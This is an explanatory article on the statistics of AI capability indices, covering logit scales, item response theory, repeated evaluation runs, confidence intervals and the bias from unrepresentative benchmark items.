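# Estimating AI capability trends from repeated evaluation runs, and the bias from unrepresentative test items

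## What a capability index measures

A capability index is a single number for each AI model, computed from the model's results on many test questions or tasks. It puts models from different years on one scale, so a reader can plot progress over time and estimate how fast it is and whether the rate changes. The two main public examples are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many published tests into one scale of general capability (Epoch AI, *Overview*). The time horizon, estimated by the Berkeley evaluation group METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

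### Items, runs and scores

Both indices begin with a table that *Data*, a chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook on AI measurement, calls a "response matrix". Each row is a model, each column is an item, and each cell records how that model did on that item. An item is one test question or task that evaluators score separately. The items they use make up the item set, and a benchmark is a published item set. A run is one attempt by one model at one item. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so repeated runs can end differently. Evaluators therefore often run a model on the same item several times under the same conditions and use the share of runs that succeed as its score on that item.

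In the invented example below, each cell gives the number of successes in ten runs. Model A came out first, B a year later, and C a year after that.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 42% |
| B | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 72% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 92% |

The right-hand column is the simplest index anyone could build. A trend is the change in an index per unit of time among the models chosen for the fit, and here it is 30 points in the first year and 20 in the second. (On tasks where a model works with tools, a row is really a model plus the software around it, and as the same chapter points out, part of the measured ability then belongs to the software.)

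A capability index uses a limited set of items to draw conclusions about a target population, meaning all the tasks its makers want to say something about, such as software engineering or mathematics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) formalised the step from items to population by treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the paper, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set even when the data don't show whether they differ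 on the wider universe. That universe of similar questions may itself differ from the target population.

### Why an average score makes a poor long series

An average score has a floor and a ceiling, and it can't distinguish between models that reach the same one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gives an example of each. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older and easier benchmark.

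The usable range of scores is narrower than 0% to 100%, because random guessing on four-option questions earns 25% and wrong answer keys lower the highest achievable score. In Lee's figures for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark from 2020, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers every question correctly can hardly score above 93%. Scores rose 42.5 points in the three years from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then 3.8 points in the next two. Some of that slowdown may be real, but most of the room for improvement was gone by 2023.

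A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that its items no longer separate them. Saturation is common. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Their rating compares the gap between the top and fifth-placed models with an estimate of measurement error. It can also be high when leading models cluster at a low score, so the 29 benchmarks are not necessarily solved.

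Developers respond to saturation by writing harder tests, but then models from different years take different tests. This sometimes happens within a single benchmark. LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, has 1,055 problems in the Stanford AIMS Lab's copy, but the older models were tested on only the first 713 or 880. The gaps are much larger across benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, even after dropping every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

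Suppose that evaluators tested model A on items 1 to 3 of the invented table, the benchmark in use at the time, and later tested B and C on items 4 to 6. A's average is 70%, B's is 50% and C's is 83%. B scores 20 percentage points below A in this series, even though it beats A on every item in the table.

### The logistic curve and the logit

The usual remedy is to stop averaging scores and to estimate two hidden quantities: an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had taken different exams. In its simplest form the probability $p$ that a model with ability $\theta$ succeeds on an item with difficulty $b$ is

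$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

This is the S-shaped logistic curve. It is nearly flat near 0% when the item is far too hard, steepest at 50%, where ability equals difficulty, and nearly flat again near 100%. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which expected success is 50%, ignoring guessing.

Solving the formula for $\theta - b$ gives the logit, the logarithm of the odds of success:

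$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

A success rate of 27% is about −1 logit, 50% is 0, 73% is about 1, and 88% is about 2. Each extra logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Above 50%, each extra logit adds fewer percentage points than the last, with gains of about 23, 15, and 7 points for the first three.

The table above came from this formula. Models A, B and C have abilities of −1, 1 and 3, and the six items have difficulties from −3 to 2 in steps of one. Each cell is the expected number of successes, rounded up or down to a whole number so that the row averages stay correct to the nearest percentage point. By construction, ability rises by two logits a year throughout. The average score rises by 30 points and then 20, and a fourth model at ability 5 would add only about 7 more, so the raw average suggests a slowdown even though ability rises at a constant rate.

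The zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. This is why Epoch AI, in its *FAQ*, calls absolute index values meaningless by themselves and asks readers to compare models instead.

Many versions of the model also include a slope, or discrimination, which multiplies $\theta - b$ and sets how fast success rises with ability when $\theta$ is near $b$. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have equal difficulty on its scale. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model must gain about 35 index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it must gain about 13. A steep benchmark clearly separates models within a narrow range of ability but barely separates those outside it.

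Switching to logits does not make a single saturated benchmark a reliable measure of progress, because the gain depends heavily on the assumed ceiling. If we treat MMLU as one item with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, GPT-4 had covered 90% of the distance between them and GPT-4.1 had covered 96%, a gain of about 0.9 logits. With a ceiling of 92% the gain is 1.2 logits, and with a ceiling of 95% it is 0.6, so a three-point disagreement about how many questions are faulty can double the measured gain.

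Results near the ceiling also carry little information about ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the same textbook, puts the information from each item at $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of solving it. The standard error of the estimated ability (the typical size of its random error) is one over the square root of the sum across items. For a hundred items that a model solves half the time, the standard error is 0.2 logits. If the model solves them 98% of the time, the standard error is about 0.7, a large fraction of a year's progress in the invented example. The observed logit is infinite in a cell with ten successes out of ten, so analysts have to estimate abilities from many cells together.

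### Run noise, item sampling error and selection bias

Even with a good scale, three kinds of error separate an observed score from a model's performance on the target population.

Run noise is the variation between repeated runs on the same item. Model A succeeded in five of ten runs on item 3, but if its true success rate is 50%, any count from two to eight would have been unsurprising. Some noise remains even when evaluators set the temperature, which controls a model's randomness, to zero. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), attributes some of this remaining noise to the way providers batch requests, and recommends several runs per item.

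Item sampling error comes from having few items. A different six items from the same source would have been slightly harder or easier, or would have suited one model better, so the averages would have changed even with a million runs per cell.

Selection bias is a systematic error that arises because items entered the set for reasons related to how models perform on them. It differs in kind from the other two, because it does not average out. For a score averaged over $n$ items with $K$ runs each, the expected squared error is

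$$B^2 + \frac{V_{\text{items}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{nK}$$

The last two terms follow from Miller's analysis. $V_{\text{items}}$ is the variance of true success rates across items, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the variance between runs on one item, averaged over items. $B$ is the gap between the average success rate in the pool the items came from and the average in the target population. Miller assumes that items are drawn at random from the target population, which makes $B$ zero.

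Some numbers help. Miller works through a case in which true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $V_{\text{items}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is 1/6. Add an assumed bias of five percentage points, and the typical errors, in points, are these:

| Design | Run noise | Item sampling error | Selection bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 run each | 4.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
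| 100 items, 10 runs each | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 items, 1 run each | 1.3 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

More runs reduce only the run noise, while more items of the same kind also reduce the item sampling error. Neither reduces the bias, so an evaluator who reports only a standard error will look increasingly certain of a number that is five points off. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* illustrates the general point with a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly. The standard error of that 86% is about 1.6 points, which is respectable, but it doesn't show whether the 500 questions resemble the tasks that people care about.

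Item sets can be unrepresentative without any bad intent. According to the same chapter, benchmark builders often start from convenience samples of existing data rather than from a specification of the domain. The International Network warns that automatic grading favours tasks a machine can easily score. If models are also better at those tasks, the benchmark will favour items on which models perform well. Developers make a set unrepresentative most directly when they want a hard benchmark and discard the items that current models already solve.

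A bias that is equal for all models doesn't change the slope of a trend, but selecting items by performance rarely affects all models equally. In the invented table, removing the items that B solved at least nine times in ten (items 1 to 3) lowers A's average from 42% to 13% and B's from 72% to 50%, but C's only from 92% to 83%. The yearly gains are 30 and 20 points on the full set and 37 and 33 points on the filtered set, so the slowdown nearly disappears.

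A fit that estimates item difficulties can correct for part of this, because it can estimate that the surviving items are harder. It corrects less well for luck and for quirks, where one model is unusually good or bad at one item given its ability and the item's difficulty. The *Reliability* chapter adds a term for these quirks to the logistic model. A filter based on B's results tends to keep the items on which B is unusually bad, so B's estimated ability comes out too low relative to A and C, and the line through the three models dips in the middle for reasons unrelated to progress.

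## What repeated runs on the same items can and cannot tell us

Running a model again on the same items is usually the easiest way to get more data, because nobody has to write or check new ones. How much more precise this makes a score depends on how much the model's success rate varies between items, compared with how much its results vary between runs on one item.

### The variance of a mean score

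Suppose a model has a fixed chance $p_i$ of solving item $i$. A single run scores 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, so the score has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$. Averaging $R$ independent runs ($R$ is the $K$ in the earlier error formula) leaves the expected score unchanged and reduces the variance to $p_i(1-p_i)/R$.

The item is itself a random draw from a pool of similar items, whose success rates have mean $\mu$ and variance $V_{\text{items}}$. By the law of total variance, the variance of an item's average score is the variance of its expected value plus the average variance that remains for a given item. That comes to $V_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{runs}}/R$, where $V_{\text{runs}}$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the pool. The mean of $n$ independent items has one $n$th of this variance, which gives the last two terms of that formula:

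$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{V_{\text{items}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{nR}$$

On pass-or-fail items the two variances always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, so the mean fixes their total and only the split is unknown. A model with a mean of 70% has a total of 0.21. Say that 0.16 of this lies between items and 0.05 between runs, and that the set has 100 items. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

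| Runs per item | Items as a sample from a pool | Items as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 0 |

The middle column shows how far the score may lie from the model's average over the whole pool. The right-hand column leaves out the item term, so it shows how far the score may lie from the model's average over unlimited runs on these same 100 items. That is the right figure for checking whether a provider has quietly changed a model. A capability index is meant to describe performance beyond its own items, so the middle column applies, and there 700 extra runs reduce the error by half a point. Using 200 items with one run each would reduce the error to 3.2 points with a quarter of the runs.

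### Intraclass correlation and the cost of pooling runs

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between items:

$$\rho = \frac{V_{\text{items}}}{V_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{runs}}}$$

$\rho$ is also the correlation between two runs of one model on the same item. Every further run gives the same results as the first when $\rho = 1$, while at $\rho = 0$ all items are equally hard for the model and another run adds as much information as another item. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.76.

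A common mistake is to treat all the runs as independent results. Eight runs on each of 100 items would then count as 800 observations, with a standard error of 1.6 points. If the items are a sample from a wider population, the true variance is larger by a factor of $1 + (R-1)\rho$, called the design effect. Here that factor is 6.3, so the standard error should be 2.5 times as large, which gives the 4.1 points in the table. If the question is only about this fixed set of items, 1.6 points is twice the correct standard error.

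Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured these quantities for code generation. They gave 16 models from five providers the 100 newest public problems on LeetCode, a programming-practice site, as of 22 March 2026. Each model attempted every problem five times under a detailed prompt and five times under a minimal one, at a temperature of 0.3. A run counted as a success only if LeetCode's own judge accepted the program. After they dropped one problem on which some requests had failed, they had a complete set of 15,840 runs.

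Their summary figures cover 14 of the models, because two had run under inconsistent settings or settings the researchers couldn't control. Under the detailed prompt, the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, with a median of 0.74. They are so high because, on average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so repeating the runs averaged out little variation. GPT-4.1, a typical case, scored 59.6%. Pooling its 495 runs gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide, but the interval should be 18.2 points wide for new problems of the same kind and 4.1 points wide for these 99 problems.

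### When another run is worth its price

Dividing the variance at one run by the variance at unlimited runs gives the most that repetition can achieve:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(R=1)}{\operatorname{Var}(R=\infty)} = 1 + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{V_{\text{items}}} = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

Zhou and colleagues call this the variance ceiling. Across models, its median was 1.34 and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. An interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repeated runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gains most.

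New items cost money too, so the best number of runs depends on prices. Let an item cost $c_{\text{item}}$ to write and verify and a run cost $c_{\text{run}}$. A budget $C$ then buys $n = C/(c_{\text{item}} + R\,c_{\text{run}})$ items. Putting this into the variance formula leaves two terms that depend on $R$: one is proportional to $V_{\text{items}}\,c_{\text{run}}R$ and grows with repetition, the other to $V_{\text{runs}}\,c_{\text{item}}/R$ and shrinks. The variance is smallest where they are equal, at

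$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{V_{\text{items}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}$$

With the study's median variances, $R^*$ is 0.53 times the square root of the ratio of item cost to run cost. Five runs are optimal when an item costs as much as 88 runs. $R^*$ passes 1 when an item costs as much as about 3.5 runs, but the number of runs must be whole, and a second run is worthwhile only when an item costs more than about seven runs. As an illustration with invented prices, $R^*$ is about 12 for a mathematics problem that costs $50 to commission and 10 cents to run, and under 2 for a long software task that costs $500 to build and $50 to run. Staying at five runs widens the interval by only 1.3% if items cost ten times as much as assumed, but by 9% if they cost a tenth as much.

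A better reason to do at least two runs is that with only one, every observed success rate is 0 or 1, so an evaluator can't tell an item the model always fails from one it failed by bad luck. With two or more, an evaluator can estimate $V_{\text{runs}}$ by averaging $\frac{R}{R-1}\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)$ over the items, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the observed success rate on item $i$. Subtracting $V_{\text{runs}}/R$ from the variance of the observed rates then gives an estimate of $V_{\text{items}}$. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs for this purpose, but the answer is rough. When they estimated the ceiling from two runs on half the problems and checked it on the other half, the average error was about 0.25, which is large compared with the 0.34 by which the median ceiling exceeds 1.

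The method carries over to other benchmarks, but the ceiling on how much repeated runs can reduce variance depends on the mix of items. In Miller's case of success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, $V_{\text{runs}}$ is twice $V_{\text{items}}$, so the ceiling is a factor of 3, and going from one run to four halves the variance. Items near a 50% success rate vary most between runs and are also the most informative about ability, so repetition helps most on a benchmark well matched to a model's level. The runs must also be independent. If a provider had served a stored answer five times, the intraclass correlation would be close to 1. Zhou and colleagues could not rule out stored answers for Qwen-Turbo.

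Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores can backfire. Miller considers true-or-false items whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each success rate becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run noise but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce that variance. If the rates are instead spread evenly between one third and 1, the average score also rises from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator has measured a different quantity. When a model answers a multiple-choice item in a single word or letter, Miller recommends using the probability it assigns to the correct answer, which removes run noise without changing the temperature.

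All of this assumes a model has a stable chance of success on each item. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked how repeatable a model's answers are on six benchmarks (MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K, MATH, PopQA and TriviaQA). From 50 responses per item by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they randomly drew two non-overlapping blocks. They compared the blocks' answer distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions that share no answers. With five responses in each block, the average divergence ranged from 0.02 on MMLU to 0.20 on PopQA. With 20, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.10.

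Hu and colleagues also sorted the responses into correct, wrong and invalid. On every benchmark, two blocks from the same item were much more alike than blocks from different items, and the rank correlation between the items' success rates in the two halves was at least 0.85. This supports treating $p_i$ as a real property of a model and an item under fixed settings, though only for the one model and settings tested.

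### Comparing two models on the same items

Many of the questions people ask of an index concern the difference between two models, such as this year's and last year's. If both attempted the same items, the evaluator should subtract their scores item by item and compute the standard error of those differences. Hard items lower both scores, so much of the item variance cancels. The variance of the mean difference between models A and B is

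$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{items},A} + V_{\text{items},B} - 2\operatorname{Cov}(p_A, p_B) + \frac{V_{\text{runs},A} + V_{\text{runs},B}}{R}\right)$$

Take two models with the variances of the earlier example, and suppose that their success rates correlate at 0.8 across items. On separate sets of 100 items, the standard error of their difference is 6.5 points with one run per item and 5.8 with eight. On a shared set, it is 4.0 points with one run and 2.8 with eight. Repetition helps more on a shared set because sharing items removes most of the item variance, so run noise makes up more of the remaining error. The ceiling that Zhou and colleagues measured on the gain from repetition applies to a single model's score. In this example, the ceiling is 1.3 for each model alone and 2.6 for the difference on a shared set.

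An evaluator can use the same formula to calculate how many items to commission. In the example, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, requires about 1,430 shared items with one run each, or 670 with eight. Miller's own worked case gives 969 items, and he advises that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. However, he makes a slip in calculating the variance of the differences, which is 1/12, not 1/9, at his assumed correlation of 0.5. Correcting it lowers the requirement to about 730 items.

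Benchmarks of 100 items are far below either figure. Zhou and colleagues recomputed their scores 2,000 times, each time drawing 99 problems at random with replacement, using the same draw for every model, and redrawing the runs within each problem. (METR uses similar resampling for its time horizon.) Even with pairing and five runs, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in Zhou and colleagues' ranking could not be separated at the 95% level. These included the pairs among the top three models, which scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%.

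### Related items and small sets

Items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question in ten languages. A model that misreads the passage may fail all its questions together, so the group holds less information than the same number of unrelated items. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

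$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{k \in g} d_k\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_k$ is the score on item $k$ minus the mean score, and $g$ runs over the groups. If results within a group are unrelated, the deviations partly cancel and the formula gives about the ordinary standard error. If they always agree, each group counts as a single item. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. With a standard error three times as large, DROP was about as informative as one ninth as many independent questions. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into many languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

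The central limit theorem says that the mean of many independent results follows a roughly normal curve, so the usual 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. On a small set this can give absurd results. A model that solves 19 of 20 items gets an interval from 85% to 105%. A model that solves all 20 gets an interval of zero width at 100%, because the standard error is calculated from the observed scores, which don't vary. The Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100% in the second case.

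Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with 3 to 100 items and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. With 100 independent items, nominal 95% intervals from the central limit theorem contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer items. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also contained it less often than their stated level. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level. On small sets of grouped items, only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups came close, and those from clustered standard errors fell short.

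The simulation favored the Bayesian methods because it drew true success rates from the same uniform distribution that those methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues varied that distribution, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the standard ones. Their argument matters most for small test sets like AIME, a competition with 15 mathematics problems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 data points.

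At around 100 items, pooling the runs reduces the coverage of confidence intervals far more than using the normal curve does. In simulations matched to three of their models, Zhou and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from pooled runs contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. Intervals that used the normal curve but treated each problem as one unit contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

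### What hierarchical Bayesian models add

Evaluation data often have several layers, with runs grouped within items, items within topics, and results missing for some AI models on some items. A hierarchical Bayesian model gives each layer its own distribution and estimates them all together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework for this approach, developed at the UK AI Security Institute.

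Such a model also uses the whole item set to estimate the success rate in each cell. Suppose an AI model solves an item in all five runs. If its success rates are spread evenly over the pool, the best estimate of its true rate on this item is 6/7, or 86%. If they cluster near 0 and 1, as in the 70% example, the estimate is 98% (assuming that the rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for proportions). Both estimates are below 100%, so perfect cells no longer produce infinite logits. Estimates are pulled towards the average, but less strongly as runs accumulate.

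Tests so far favour hierarchical models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares them with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. On a benchmark of tasks that AI models carry out with tools, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. NIST found that mixed models, a closely related family, gave similar averages to simpler methods and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently, provided the analyst specified them well. These models assume more about the data than simpler methods do, though an analyst can check some of those assumptions.

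Evaluators can still answer the narrower question with a Bayesian analysis. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of each outcome on each item and recommend adding runs until the interval is as narrow as the evaluator wants. They tested this on sets of competition problems, including AIME, and found that model rankings settled with far fewer runs than under pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. But extra runs can narrow the interval this way only because the analysis treats the items as fixed, and they don't add to AIME's 15 problems.

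### Repetition and bias

Repeated runs can expose faulty items. Hu and colleagues ran six Qwen3 models of increasing size and flagged items on which stronger models did significantly worse than weaker ones. One was a GSM8K problem about a man who staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 in the morning until 11 at night. The correct total is 1,800, but the answer key gives 360 because whoever wrote the solution counted only three hours. The three largest models answered 1,800 in all 60 runs and scored zero, while a much smaller one answered 360 in 19 of 20 runs and scored 95%. More runs would only have made those scores more precise. The evidence of a fault came from comparing the models and then reading the question.

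Likewise, repeated runs on an unrepresentative item set narrow the interval around that set's average, even if the average is biased. If earlier runs decided which items stayed, fresh runs do remove the effect of luck in those runs from the scores. With unlimited runs on the filtered version of the invented table (items 4 to 6), models A, B and C would average 15%, 50% and 85%. That is an even gain of 35 points a year, whereas the full set shows a slowdown.

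## Estimating ability and item difficulty together

The logistic curve behind the invented table is the simplest model in item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict each result from the AI model's ability and the item's properties. In the simplest model, items differ only in difficulty.

### One, two or three parameters per item

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of its textbook, lists three standard versions: the Rasch or one-parameter logistic model (1PL), the two-parameter model (2PL) and the three-parameter model (3PL). For model $m$ and item $i$, they give the probability of success as

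$$\text{1PL:}\quad p_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

$$\text{2PL:}\quad p_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

$$\text{3PL:}\quad p_{mi} = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

The difficulty $b_i$ moves the curve left or right along the ability scale, and the slope $a_i$ sets how steep it is. When ability rises from one unit below an item's difficulty to one unit above, the chance of success rises from 27% to 73% at a slope of 1, but from 12% to 88% at a slope of 2. A slope near zero means results on the item have little to do with ability, and a negative slope means stronger models do worse, as on the GSM8K problem with the wrong answer key. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) shows two MMLU items on which some models did worse than models that were weaker on the rest of the benchmark.

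The floor $c_i$ is the success rate of a model with no relevant ability, about 25% on a four-option question. With this floor, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, so the definition of difficulty as the 50% point holds only when guessing is ignored. In all three versions, the success rate approaches 100% as ability increases, so none of them describes an item that even the best models sometimes fail because its answer key is wrong.

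Item response models with more parameters usually fit the data better. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 3PL fitted better than 2PL, and 2PL better than 1PL, in most of the benchmark slices it examined. But each extra parameter has to be estimated from the same limited number of tested AI models.

### Fitting everything at once

If a model's runs on an item are independent, the probability of $k$ successes in $R$ runs follows the binomial formula:

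$$P(k \mid \theta_m, a_i, b_i) = \binom{R}{k}\,p_{mi}^{\,k}\,(1-p_{mi})^{R-k}$$

Five successes in ten runs have a probability of 25% if the true success rate is 50%, and 10% if it is 30%, so that result favours the first value by a factor of 2.4. Multiplying the probabilities for all tested cells gives the likelihood of the whole table, and joint estimation looks for the abilities and item parameters that maximise it. Leaving out untested cells in this way matters because simple averaging can fail substantially when many cells are missing and items differ widely in difficulty, as *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations. The combination of the two conditions adds further error. The paper presents IRT as a likely remedy but has not yet checked this on real results.

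Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a standard procedure that alternates between models and items:

1. Choose starting values, for example the logit of each model's average score as its ability.
2. Hold the item parameters fixed and find the ability that makes each model's results most likely.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the difficulty and slope that make each item's results most likely. For one item, this is an ordinary logistic regression of its results on the models' abilities.
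4. Shift and stretch the scale to meet the chosen convention (explained below).
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

In the 2PL model, the slope multiplies the ability and both are unknown, so the likelihood can have several peaks. The fitting procedure may stop at one that isn't the highest, so trying several starting points is sensible.

In the 2PL model with $R$ runs per item, step 2 amounts to solving

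$$\sum_i a_i\,(k_{mi} - R\,p_{mi}) = 0$$

The estimated ability is the one at which expected successes equal observed successes, with each item weighted by its slope. Under 1PL all the weights are equal, so two models with the same total on the same items always get the same ability. Under 2PL, they can get different abilities if they fail items with different slopes, and Jo and Wilson (2026) warn in *Position* that readers can easily misinterpret this. Takayama and Shimizu saw the effect in MMLU's questions on high school government and politics. When they plotted ability against the average probability of a correct answer, the models split into separate bands, one of which consisted mostly of models derived from those of the French company Mistral.

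For the invented table of three models and six items, a 1PL fit puts B 2.1 logits above A and C 1.9 logits above B. Both true gaps are 2 logits, and the small error comes from rounding the counts to whole numbers. The fit removes nearly all of the apparent slowdown in the average scores.

### Location and scale are conventions

The results in the table depend only on $a_i(\theta_m - b_i)$. For any number $m_0$ and any positive $s$, an analyst can replace the parameters by

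$$\theta_m^* = \frac{\theta_m - m_0}{s}, \qquad b_i^* = \frac{b_i - m_0}{s}, \qquad a_i^* = s\,a_i$$

and every predicted probability stays the same. Abilities of −1, 1 and 3 with slopes of 1 fit exactly as well as abilities of −1, 0 and 1 with slopes of 2. No amount of data can decide between them, so the analyst has to fix the origin and the unit by convention. (Under 1PL, setting every slope to 1 already fixes the unit.) Analysts also require most or all slopes to be positive, since otherwise they could turn the whole scale upside down.

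A common convention sets the mean ability of a reference group of models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Takayama and Shimizu do this separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, so a value of 1 in psychology is not comparable to a 1 in algebra. Adding newly released models to the reference group changes every earlier value. Changing the origin or unit in this way doesn't change the ratio of one year's gain to another's, so a claim that progress doubled in speed doesn't depend on the convention.

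The shape of an ability trend depends on the choice of a logistic curve. Writing $T = e^{\theta}$ and $\beta = e^{b}$ turns the 1PL formula into $p = T/(T+\beta)$, which gives identical predictions. An ability that rises by two logits a year on the first scale is multiplied by 7.4 each year on the second. Steady progress in logits is exponential progress in $T$, and the test results can't show which scale is natural.

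### Which items carry information

An item helps to locate a model's ability only if a small change in ability would noticeably change the chance of success. Statisticians measure this by the Fisher information, which is the squared slope of the curve at that point divided by the variance of a single result. In the 2PL model the curve has slope $a\,p(1-p)$ and a single run has variance $p(1-p)$, so the information per run is

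$$I(\theta) = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

It is largest at $p = 50\%$, where ability equals difficulty. *Reliability*, the textbook chapter cited earlier, gives the special case with a slope of 1. The table below adds the effects of slope and guessing, and its last row uses the corresponding 3PL formula.

| Item | Ability 2 below difficulty | Equal to difficulty | 2 above | 4 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1, no guessing | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
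| Slope 2, no guessing | 0.071 | 1.000 | 0.071 | 0.001 |
| Slope 1, 25% floor | 0.028 | 0.150 | 0.076 | 0.013 |

For a model four logits above an item of slope 1, an evaluator needs 14 runs to learn as much about the model's ability as from one run on an item of matching difficulty. Doubling the slope quadruples the information where ability equals difficulty but lowers it farther away. Guessing reduces information most when the model's ability is below the item's difficulty, because many of a weak model's successes are luck. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), questions from the HellaSwag benchmark gave the most information about a model halfway through a simulated training run when their difficulty was near the model's ability, and slope mattered most for those questions.

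A benchmark's total information is the sum of its items' information, so it peaks where most of its steep items lie. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, fitted 2PL models to five benchmarks with readable question-level logs: GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA Verified, SWE-bench Verified, a mock version of AIME and a set of chess puzzles. On all five, the information curve peaked below the 90th percentile of capability for that benchmark. The items were therefore best at separating models weaker than the top ones, even though a trend usually depends on the top models.

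The direction is plausible for fairly old benchmarks, but each fit uses only 10 to 30 models. Even if 30 models all had known abilities exactly equal to an item's difficulty and each attempted it once, the standard error of that difficulty would be 0.37 logits. With 10 models it would be 0.63. The mock AIME fit also used just 11 items, and abilities estimated from the chess puzzles were almost uncorrelated with Zhu's overall capability scale (a rank correlation of 0.10, against 0.81 for GPQA Diamond).

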